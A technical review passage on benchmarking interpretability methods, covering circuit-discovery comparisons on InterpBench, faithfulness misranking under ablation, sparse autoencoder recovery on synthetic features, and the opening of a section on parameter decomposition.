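Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023 and tested it on compiled transformers and on circuits that human analysts had published. For a compiled model that reverses a list, Wizwand's *Circuit Discovery on Tracr-Reverse (AUC)*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists an AUROC of 1 for ACDC on both components and edges. AUROC is the chance that a planted edge scores higher than one outside the circuit. Subnetwork probing scored 1 for components and 0.80 for edges, and HISP, an older gradient-based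 method, scored 0.75 and 0.58. On the published circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing did about equally well.

A perfect score on a compiled model is not very informative, because almost everything outside the planted circuit is inactive. Gupta and colleagues tested ACDC on compiled models and on SIIT models, which they trained to contain the same circuits. ACDC's edge-level AUROC was at least as high on the compiled model as on the SIIT model for all but five tasks.

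### Five methods on 16 InterpBench models

Gupta and colleagues then ran ACDC, node SP, edge SP, EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main models in InterpBench. They varied each method's threshold or penalty to get circuits of different sizes and calculated an edge-level AUROC for each model. Because SIIT plants whole heads, they counted a head as found if a method selected any part of it.

The table compares ACDC with the other methods. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC is higher than one from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference.

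| ACDC compared with | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Node SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Edge SP | 0.541 | 0.028 |

ACDC was clearly better than plain EAP and node SP. Its lead over edge SP is doubtful, because the p-value of 0.028 would not remain significant after a standard correction for the ten pairwise comparisons the researchers made. ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly, but 16 models are too few to rule out a modest difference, so this result does not establish Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks.

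The p-values in the table do not match the Mann-Whitney test that the paper names, which treats the two sets of AUROCs as independent. With 16 values in each set and an effect size of 0.541, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 (author's calculation), but the table lists 0.028. The published values are close to what a paired test could give. A paired test compares the methods on each model, so it is the better choice when every method ran on the same models. It also explains how a small effect can have a low p-value, because edge SP was fairly consistently behind ACDC, though usually only slightly.

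The comparison with node SP is somewhat unfair in a way its p-value doesn't reflect. Node SP selects components, so the researchers converted its output to edges by counting an edge as selected if the components at both ends were. Suppose the planted circuit runs from the input to an MLP, then to a head, then to the output. Even if node SP picked exactly the right components, the conversion would add direct edges from the input to the head and from the MLP to the output. Some of node SP's false positives therefore come from the conversion. Edge SP avoids this problem, and its results were much closer to ACDC's.

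On one model, which decides whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and the researchers have not explained why.

### Do very small gradients explain EAP's low scores?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the very small gradients of their SIIT models could explain why EAP and SP did worse than ACDC. For the classification tasks, EAP used the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. At p = 0.6 the gradient is −0.4, and at p = 0.999 it is −0.001, so when p is close to 1, almost no gradient reaches the model's edges. If this is why EAP did badly, its poor result comes from how Gupta and colleagues trained the models.

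Small gradients alone cannot lower an AUROC, though, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and dividing every score by 1,000 leaves that order unchanged. The gradients must also be distorted unevenly, as they would be if an important edge fed a flat part of a ReLU while an unimportant edge did not. EAP-IG's good results fit this explanation, because part of its path lies closer to the corrupted input, where the model is less certain and fewer units are in a flat region.

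Plain EAP also trails EAP-IG outside InterpBench. Geng and colleagues ran both methods on four tasks in pretrained language models and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the same answers as the full model. EAP did worse on three of the four. On the Mary-and-John task, its circuits averaged 90.5% agreement, compared with 98.1% for EAP-IG. EAP's weakness is therefore real, but the gap on InterpBench may not be the same size in other models. An experimenter could test whether the training procedure affects the gap by saving copies of an SIIT model during training and running EAP on each. If the AUROC falls as the model becomes more certain, while the planted circuit stays the same, the training procedure contributes to the gap.

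### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Real models have no planted circuit to compare with, so researchers usually choose between candidate circuits by faithfulness. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues examined whether the more faithful of two equal-sized circuits is also the better one. They used ten InterpBench models and four tasks with published circuits: the Mary-and-John sentence, completing a span of years with a later year, completing Python documentation, and forming acronyms.

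They measured faithfulness on one set of 100 prompts, as

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the full model's output and that of circuit S)

To do so, they ablated everything outside the circuit, using values from other prompts (resampling), averages or zeros. On another 100 prompts they measured Q(S), the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model. For the task with years, Q is instead the share of completions that name a later year. They always measured Q with resampling, using three other prompts for each test prompt. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower, faithfulness misranks the pair when

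Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In their first experiment, they used no discovery method and instead replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of the components in each known or published circuit with others from outside it. In their second, they ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and edge SP 30 times on each task and cut every result to the size of the known circuit, which gave 1,680 circuits. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked a pair of candidates. The last column shows the rate expected from a coin toss, which is half the share of pairs with different Q (author's calculation).

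| Candidates compared | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited circuits, all 14 tasks | 3.7% | 8.3% | 33.0% | 45% |
| Discovered circuits, pretrained models | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% | 42% |
| Discovered circuits, InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% | 31% |

With zero ablation, faithfulness was barely better than chance at choosing between discovered circuits. With resampling it was much better, but in the pretrained models it still misranked from 13.2% of pairs (edge SP) to 24.4% (EAP-IG). The rate is probably highest for EAP-IG because most of its circuits were good and had similar Q, which makes them harder to rank.

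The effect of the ablation method also depends on the task. For edited circuits on the task with years, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with resampling to 53.4% with zero ablation. On the Mary-and-John task, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs that compared the published circuit with an edited version, while zero ablation misranked 3.9%. Using a different formula for faithfulness did not help much. With resampling in pretrained models, two formulas based on the margin between right and wrong answers misranked 16.4% and 17.6% of the discovered pairs, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence.

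Most of the mistakes with resampling were small. Among discovered circuits in pretrained models, the median loss from following the faithfulness score was 0.67 percentage points. On a task with one answer per prompt, that is two of the 300 answers used to compute each Q, so chance could easily have determined which circuit had the higher Q. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed in Q by five points or more. With zero ablation, 506 of 2,192 did, so its errors were more serious as well as more common.

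### Restoring signals from the intact model

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to the altered inputs that a circuit receives during ablation, which they call context distortion. Some circuits tolerate these changes better than others. To test this explanation, they selected 100 pairs of discovered circuits, or of a discovered and a known circuit, that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts. Each pair differed by at least 0.5 points in Q. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits:

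1. Group the ablated connections by the component that receives them.
2. Choose a random 80% of the groups and give them the signals they have in the intact model. Leave everything else ablated.
3. Check whether faithfulness now prefers the circuit with the higher original Q.
4. Try ten such selections, then repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups.
5. Test every successful selection on the second set of prompts, and count the pair as repaired if the ranking is right there too.

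This repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that faithfulness had misranked with resampling. In 60 cases, restoring 5% of the groups was enough, which typically meant correcting the inputs to one component. Natural activations from another prompt can therefore disturb a circuit enough to change its ranking.

The result shows that the altered inputs affect the ranking, but the figure of 96 overstates how specific the repair is. A pair of circuits has only two possible orders, and each pair had up to 50 chances to switch. The second set of prompts guards against switches that happen only on the first set, but it does not show that restoring signals tends to correct rankings rather than just change them. Geng and colleagues did not run matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to 100 pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If restoring signals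 reversed nearly as many of those, the 96 repairs would mostly show that rankings are unstable. Restored signals might also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself. The researchers acknowledge this, so they do not propose restoration as a new faithfulness score.

### Is the circuit with the higher Q really better?

The argument depends on Q, which measures agreement with the model's answers. A high faithfulness score and a low Q do not necessarily mean that faithfulness is wrong. Suppose the full model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.90 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51. The first circuit has the higher Q because it chooses the same answer as the model. But the second circuit's probabilities are much closer to the model's, with a KL divergence from the model of only 0.007, compared with 0.41 for the first.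 Preferring the second circuit still counts as misranking here.

The researchers also measured Q by running circuits in an altered context, where everything outside the circuit takes its value from other prompts. This favors resampling in the comparison of ablations, because it is the only one that evaluates faithfulness the same way Q does. If the researchers had measured Q with mean ablation, mean ablation might have had the lowest rate of misranking.

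In the InterpBench models, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the planted circuit on nine of the ten tasks and tied with it on the tenth. On the list-reversal task, 30 EAP-IG circuits averaged 100% agreement, compared with 97.8% for the planted circuit. With zero ablation, the planted circuit scored higher on faithfulness than all 30. An experimenter testing for recovery of the planted circuit would count this as 30 correct choices, but Geng and colleagues count it as 30 misrankings.

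The planted circuit may not be the right choice in those cases either, because of how the researchers represented it. InterpBench specifies components, so they converted each planted circuit into edges by keeping every outgoing connection of every planted component. For the list-reversing model, this turned 14 listed edges into 177. An EAP-IG circuit with 177 edges might contain all the essential ones and differ from the planted circuit only in connections that carry nothing useful. To check this, the researchers would have to report how many of the essential planted edges each discovered circuit contains.

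The edited circuits provide a clearer test because their overlap with the planted circuit is known. In an InterpBench model that swaps neighbouring items in a list, replacing 75% of the planted edges reduced average agreement with the model from 99.9% to 10.8%. But with zero ablation, all 30 of these damaged circuits scored higher on faithfulness than the planted one. Here the circuit with the higher Q also has more of the planted edges, so the failure does not depend on using Q as the standard. The planted circuit probably scores lower because SIIT models can rely on constant signals from outside it. Without those signals, it may give confident wrong answers, which KL divergence penalises more heavily than the less confident output of a circuit that barely works.

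With resampling, by contrast, faithfulness misranked only 50 of 1,769 pairs (2.8%) of a planted circuit and an edited version of it. In all 50, the two circuits differed by less than five points in Q. Faithfulness with resampling is therefore good at telling a planted circuit from a damaged copy. There is weaker evidence that it fails to recognise the true mechanism among good discovered circuits, because nobody has yet compared its rankings of those circuits with the planted edges. Geng and colleagues accept this limit and describe their result as a failure to rank behaviour, not as a test of whether a circuit is the real mechanism.

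Counting shared edges would still leave the problem of tied scores. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs and compared the circuits of a normal model with those of one in which 75% of the weights were zero. When they selected the top ten attention heads with a fixed rule for ties, the two models appeared to share many heads. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low throughout and sometimes close to that of a random baseline. A fixed rule can create overlap by picking the same heads from tied ones in both models. AUROC avoids this problem by giving half credit for a tie, but precision and recall do not, so experimenters who report them should break ties at random and average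 over several draws.

### How the rankings compare with MIB

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025), mostly uses pretrained language models, which have no planted ground truth. Its circuit track scores methods by how well circuits of increasing size preserve the model's performance. Methods that learn a mask and attribution methods such as EAP and EAP-IG did best.

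MIB and InterpBench both find that integrated gradients improve on plain EAP and that learning a mask over edges is competitive. Geng and colleagues' behavioural scores partly support both findings. The table gives the average Q of the circuits each method found.

| Task | Known or published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 99.0% | 90.5% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
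| Later year | 99.7% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Python documentation | 34.0% | 27.9% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% |
| Acronyms | 87.7% | 84.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% | 33.1% |
| InterpBench, average of ten tasks | 99.0% | 86.7% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 98.2% |

EAP-IG is the most dependable method in the table, though never far ahead of ACDC. EAP's low average on InterpBench comes mainly from two tasks, on which its circuits agreed with the model only 26% and 59% of the time. Edge SP is best on two of the pretrained tasks and worst on the other two. For the acronym task, the researchers adapted Edge SP to mask whole heads, which may have contributed to its poor result.

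The agreement on EAP-IG is useful because the three rankings use different standards: planted edges in InterpBench, preserved performance in MIB, and matching answers in the table. ACDC's position is less certain, since it shared the lead when Gupta and colleagues scored planted edges, but MIB's main finding favours attribution and learned masks. MIB also scores each circuit by ablating everything outside it, so context distortion could affect the scores. Averaging over many circuits and sizes would reduce random errors in the ranking, but not a bias towards methods whose circuits happen to tolerate ablation well.

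## Testing sparse autoencoders on known features

An SAE only ever receives activations, so an experimenter can test it without a transformer, on artificial activations built from a chosen dictionary.

### Generating the activations

Many earlier tests of this kind used fewer than ten independent features. SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and gives them relationships like those between real concepts. It generates each activation in five steps:

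1. Draw a number g_i from a normal distribution for every feature. The numbers depend partly on 25 shared random factors, so they are weakly correlated, typically by about 0.05 in either direction (author's calculation).
2. Switch feature i on if g_i exceeds its threshold. A feature that should fire on 2% of inputs has a threshold of 2.05.
3. Switch off any feature whose parent is off. If several children of the same parent are on, keep one at random.
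4. Give each remaining feature a strength, usually between 4 and 5, and make a child stronger when its parent is stronger.
5. Multiply each direction by its feature's strength, add up the results, and add a small constant vector.

The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. The trees contain 10,880 features, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree.

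Because step 3 switches some features off, the generator first switches children on more often than their target rates. Suppose a parent fires on 10% of inputs and each of its four children should fire on 2%. If the generator switched a child on for only 2% of inputs, removing it whenever the parent was off would leave it firing on 0.2%. The generator therefore raises the child's initial rate to 20% to correct for the parent, and then to 32% to allow for siblings that displace it. After step 3, the child fires on almost exactly 2% of inputs (author's calculation).

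| Setting | What it imitates | Difficulty for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions | Superposition | Interference between features |
| Firing rates that follow a power law | A few common concepts and many rare ones | Missed rare features |
| Correlated firing | Concepts that occur in the same texts | Hedging |
| Parents and children | "Animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" | Absorption |
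| Mutually exclusive siblings | An animal that is a dog is not a bird | No separate test |
| Varying strengths | Concepts that are more or less prominent | Weak firings that look like interference |

Absorption happens when the unit for a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific unit already represents the general feature there. Suppose "dog" and "golden retriever" have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1 when the text mentions a retriever. An SAE with one unit per feature uses two active units, with a total activation of 2. A single unit that points along the sum of the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower when the SAE has a combined unit for retrievers and a "dog" unit that activates only for other dogs.

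Hedging happens when an SAE has too few units and mixes correlated features. Suppose feature B fires on 30% of the inputs where feature A fires and rarely fires otherwise, and the SAE has a unit for A but none for B. Adding 0.3 of B's direction to A's unit lowers the average squared error on the inputs where A fires from 0.30 to 0.21. Training therefore moves the unit away from A's true direction.

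### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 units, on 200 million activations:

- **Standard** SAEs penalise the total activity.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each unit.
- **BatchTopK** SAEs keep the strongest activities across a batch of inputs, so that an average of k units fire per input.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs in which the first 128, 512 and 2,048 units must also reconstruct the input on their own. This pushes general features into the early units.
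- **Matching pursuit** SAEs choose units one at a time. They find the unit whose direction best fits the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the search on what is left.

None of the SAEs recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, even though their reconstruction was poor. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did badly on both measures of recovery. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were in between and close to each other.

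To see how much better a detector could do, the researchers trained a supervised probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974. Each probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, as a unit in a standard SAE encoder does, so such an encoder could detect the features much better than the trained SAEs did. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1 but counted an SAE unit as firing at any activity above zero. The two averages may also cover different features, since the SAE's score depends on which features its units match.

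The probes also did much better than a simple projection onto the true directions, which by the earlier estimate would mark about 140 inactive features as active on each input. A trained probe can tilt away from the directions of other common features, and the average leaves out the rarest three quarters of the features.

Matching pursuit behaved most strangely when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to as few as 256. The added crowding lowered the explained variance of the other SAEs but raised that of matching pursuit, while its MCC and F1 fell. A rough calculation with random directions shows how a thorough search in a crowded space can fit an activation quite well with entirely wrong directions. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random directions has a cosine of about 0.13 with a given activation, so subtracting its contribution removes 0.13² ≈ 1.7% of the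 squared length, and 25 steps remove about 35%. In 256 dimensions, each step removes about 5%, and 25 steps remove about 73% (author's calculation).

Other changes to the generator also moved reconstruction and recovery in different directions. Stronger correlations between features increased the explained variance of most SAEs but slightly lowered F1, as hedging would predict. More variable firing strengths improved MCC but lowered F1, probably because strong firings reveal a feature's direction while weak ones are hard to tell from interference.

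### When training finds only the common features

Korznikov and colleagues used a simpler but more crowded generator, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 units and an average of 20 active units, matching the data. The features fired at equal rates in one data set and at rates from about 6% down to three in a million in the other.

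With equal rates, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any unit of the BatchTopK SAE. A TopK SAE, which keeps exactly the k strongest units on every input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The researchers suggest that this fixed limit allows fewer alternative solutions.

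The recovery rates of 7–9% come from the data in which features fire at uneven rates. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance on this data, and TopK recovered 43% of the features. Almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most common. If the recovered features were exactly the most common, the 7–9% would account for 50–59% of all firings, and TopK's 43% for nearly 99% (author's calculation). An SAE can therefore miss most of the features with little loss in reconstruction quality. Whether this matters depends on the use; an auditor, for example, might be looking for a rare feature.

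Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four architectures on SynthSAEBench. Recovery in the table is the highest cosine similarity between a feature's planted direction and any learned direction, averaged over features.

| SAE | Explained variance, k = 20 | Recovery, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 | Recovery, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
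| BatchTopK | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka SAEs came last here, although they came first in the original study of the same benchmark. The original study did not include plain TopK, and the two groups used different scores and training procedures. Matryoshka SAEs may be especially sensitive to training, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to add a loss to reduce the number of units that almost never fired. Until someone reruns both procedures with the same score, neither ranking of architectures is reliable. In both studies, explained variance was a poor guide to recovery. In the table, TopK with k = 20 and BatchTopK with k = 100 explain almost the same variance but differ greatly in recovery.

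### Random baselines on real activations

Real activations have no planted dictionary, but a null control can still show whether a good score requires learned features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 units on activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, while the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions only as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
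- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table shows the results for BatchTopK with an average of 160 active units. The probing score is the single best unit's accuracy at detecting a concept such as positive sentiment, where chance is 0.5. The editing test replaces unit activities for "Paris" with those for another city, such as Tokyo. A good edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language Parisians speak as French.

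| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE's labels were also nearly as accurate as the trained SAE's (0.88 compared with 0.90). But no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, so the researchers' conclusion that their baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. Across two architectures and three model layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. These comparisons used only three training runs per SAE.

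The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. The soft-frozen decoder has plenty of room to learn, because a unit with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. A random direction in this model typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with a feature. A tighter limit of 0.95 allows a cosine of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, and it lowered the editing score only to 0.68. But a completely frozen decoder scored 0.55, so some movement seems to matter for editing.

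The frozen decoder is not a proper null control for probing either, because probing uses only the units' activities, which come from a trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the fairer comparison, and its score of 0.64 suggests that much of the trained SAE's lead over chance comes from having 73,728 units to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the scores, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing.

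A different null control keeps the SAE's training intact and randomises the model it explains. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several random versions of Pythia, and the SAE labels were often about as good as a trained model's. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, one did this for everything except the token embeddings, and one used the weights from before training began. Labels were near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so readable units need some consistent information about the words.

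Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate trained models from random ones. For each SAE unit, they calculated the share p_t of its total activity that fell on each token t, and then the entropy −Σ p_t log₂ p_t. A unit that fires only on "France" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy increased in later layers of trained models, as it should if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in random models. The control with changing embeddings also had high entropy, so high entropy is evidence of abstraction only when the unit's labels are also accurate.

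### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

An SAE may produce poor codes because it learned the wrong dictionary, or because its encoder computes the wrong codes for the right dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes by changing one part at a time. They replaced the encoder with FISTA, a slower algorithm that solves for each code separately.

| Dictionary | How they found the codes | Result |
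|---|---|---|
| From the SAE | SAE encoder | Poor recovery |
| From the SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | No meaningful improvement |
| From the SAE | FISTA, starting from the SAE's code | No meaningful improvement |
| The true one | FISTA | Near-perfect recovery |

Changing the dictionary while keeping the same algorithm made the difference, and the directions the SAEs had learned were substantially wrong. FISTA with the true dictionary was about 97% accurate at predicting whether a chosen feature was strongly active in combinations of features left out of the training data. Training the SAEs on more data did not close the gap.

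The experiment shows that the learned dictionary is at fault, but it does not rule out faults in the encoder. When the dictionary is wrong, even a perfect encoder produces wrong codes, so replacing the encoder reveals little about the quality of the original. The comparison did not include an SAE encoder trained to produce codes for the true dictionary, which would have measured the encoder's own errors. The encoder might also have contributed to the dictionary's errors, because the SAE learns both together. Consistent with this, classical dictionary learning, which uses FISTA throughout training, learned better dictionaries than SAEs on small problems, though it too fails on large ones.

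When classical dictionary learning started from an SAE's dictionary, only a TopK SAE gave it a clear head start, which fits TopK's good results with equal firing rates.

On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, classifiers using codes from classical dictionary learning averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text tasks, compared with 94.6% for TopK SAE codes and 95.6% for raw activations. This shows that the classical method is practical with 16,384 units, but it is not evidence that the method found the model's real features, because raw activations worked almost as well.

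### Do standard scores track recovery?

SAEBench is the standard collection of scores for comparing SAEs trained on language models. Chanin tested three of its scores on SAEs whose true recovery he could calculate:

- **Sparse probing** trains a classifier on the few units that best predict a concept.
- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** ablates the units most important for detecting one class, such as a profession, and checks that other classes suffer less.
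- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are male. It then ablates the units tied to the irrelevant concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity, and built artificial versions of each task from planted features. Since the SAEs had 4,096 units, he assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, so tasks based on rarer features served as a negative control. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC. With 35 SAEs, correlations between about −0.33 and 0.33 could easily be due to chance (author's calculation).

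| Score | Units used or ablated | Common features | Rare features (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | – |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | – |

Of the three metrics, only sparse probing behaves as it should. TPP tracks recovery better on the control tasks than on the features the SAE should have learned. SCR looks reasonable with 10 units but ranks the SAEs largely in the wrong order with 500. Even with 10 units, SCR scored a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In variations of the synthetic model, SCR's correlation with the MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

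On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, TPP and SCR scores with 500 units worsened as SAE training continued. Re-evaluating a single SAE with new random seeds changed its TPP score with 50 units by about 23% of the average, compared with 0.2% for a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets. Chanin recommends dropping both metrics.

A sparse probing score can rank SAEs correctly and still be too high for a bad one, so these results need not conflict with those for the frozen baselines, which did fairly well at sparse probing without learning a full dictionary. Among the ordinary trained SAEs that Chanin compared, a higher probing score usually meant better recovery. Korznikov and colleagues showed that a high score does not prove that an SAE has learned features. Sparse probing also stops distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 units, nearly all the trained SAEs had an accuracy above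 0.99 on single common features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The 35 SAEs come from only five architectures, so they are not independent cases, and the correlations might be different for a new design.

Label quality and editing, the other two main scores, remain untested in this way because they need real text or a working language model.

### Units that match a feature but never fire for it

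The MCC compares directions, so a unit can also raise the score without ever responding to its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such units in a small network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of the features well and dropped the other 10. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 units on the network's activations and paired each of the 22 features with the unit closest in direction, ignoring the sign. Bal then presented each feature alone, set its unit to zero, and measured how the network's output changed.

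In a deliberately poor SAE, 17 of 22 pairs (77%) were causally inert. Only one of those 17 passed a standard recovery test, a cosine of at least 0.90, so the SAE had not recovered the other 16. The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that up to 77% of the features that passed the test were causally inert.

Bal then retrained the SAEs with a fully reproducible procedure. In the good SAE (k = 4), all 22 features passed the test and 2 were inert. In the poor one (k = 13), 18 passed and 3 were inert. The second audit did not really repeat the first, because the poor SAE was much better than earlier SAEs with k = 13, which had recovered only about 11% of the features.

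All five features were inert for the same reason. The network stores some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one unit for both. A unit's activity cannot be negative, so the unit fires for one feature and never for the other. In one case, the unit's direction had a cosine of −0.9997 with the feature it never fired for, which counts as an almost perfect match under the MCC because the MCC ignores sign. A score that included the sign would have rejected all five matches, and measuring recall would also have exposed them.

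Setting these units to negative values did change the ignored features, with little effect on others. A direction can therefore be effective for steering the network even if it is useless for detecting a feature. However, no ordinary input would make a unit's activity negative, so this kind of steering uses the unit in a way that the SAE never does.

Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and a much lower cosine threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts passed, and one of them was inert. Seven is too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

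### Are these tests too hard?

One objection to SynthSAEBench is that an SAE with 4,096 units cannot represent 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that they chose this width deliberately, because SAEs for language models are also narrower than the number of features in the model. They regard good recovery by a narrow SAE as the goal. The scores are fair in this respect, since an SAE that learned 4,096 features and ignored the rest could still get a perfect MCC and F1. But the ordinary training objective does not favour that solution, because an SAE with too few units reduces its error by mixing features, as the hedging example shows. A low score may therefore result from the training objective, in which case a better optimiser would not fix it.

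In 100 dimensions, the SAEs had as many units as there were features, so width does not explain their failures. When features fired at equal rates, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, even though the space has only about half the dimensions needed to guarantee recovery of the codes. The other three architectures therefore failed at a task that SAE training can solve. When the rates were uneven, TopK missed 57% of the features, and no comparable result shows that SAE training can recover them. A shortage of examples might be part of the reason, since a feature that fires three times in a million inputs appears only about 300 times in 100 million activations.

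Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would be even harder because it would add correlations between features. That is plausible, but a real model also has thousands of dimensions, which reduces interference. SynthSAEBench has enough dimensions for the guarantee on reading codes to apply, and probes easily detect its common features. Its SAEs still did much worse than the probes, so crowding cannot fully explain why SAEs do poorly.

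Both generators also leave out a difficulty of real activations that has nothing to do with whether features are recoverable. In some networks, a few coordinates have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain how this disables SAE units. For an activation x with mean μ, a unit with encoder weights w initially receives the input

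w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

If μ is large, the constant first term dominates. Units that point away from μ then never fire, so they receive no training signal from the reconstruction. Let γ be the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a sample of 100,000 inputs, the expected share of units disabled this way at the start of training is Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero for γ = 1. For γ = 15, which is roughly the value of γ for the protein model AlphaFold 3, it is about 39%. In a TopK SAE, many more units are disabled because the same few always have the highest activations.

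For AlphaFold 3, subtracting the mean from the activations before training reduced the share of initially inactive units from 98% to under 5%. The constant vector in SynthSAEBench has a length of only 0.5, compared with about 28 for a typical activation. An SAE could therefore do well on the benchmark and still lose most of its units on a model like AlphaFold 3. Lengthening the constant vector would add this difficulty to the benchmark.

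## Testing weight decomposition on toy networks

SAEs split a network's activations into features. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights, which do the computing, into simple parts that add up to the original network, with only a few parts needed for any one input. For instance, a language model might need only a small part of its weights to complete "The capital city of France is". Researchers have tested these methods on toy networks for which they thought they knew the right split, but one of those splits later came into doubt.

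### From attributions to random masks

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the weights as one long vector θ and looks for components P₁, …, P_C of the same length. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

‖θ − ΣP_c‖² + α · D(f(x; θ), f(x; P_top)) + β · Σσ^p

The first term makes the components add up to the weights. Papers on parameter decomposition call this faithfulness, which differs from the faithfulness of a circuit. In the second term, P_top is the sum of the components that matter most for the input x, and D measures how much the network's output changes when only these components are used. The third term applies to the singular values σ of the active components' matrices, with p below 1, and favours low-rank matrices, which do simple things. A rank-one matrix,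 for example, reads one direction and writes one direction.

APD has three practical weaknesses. Every component is as large as the whole network, so 100 components take 100 times as much memory as the network. The experimenter has to choose in advance how many components may be active, and the results are very sensitive to that number. APD also uses gradients to estimate which components matter, and these estimates can be badly wrong, as they are in edge attribution patching.

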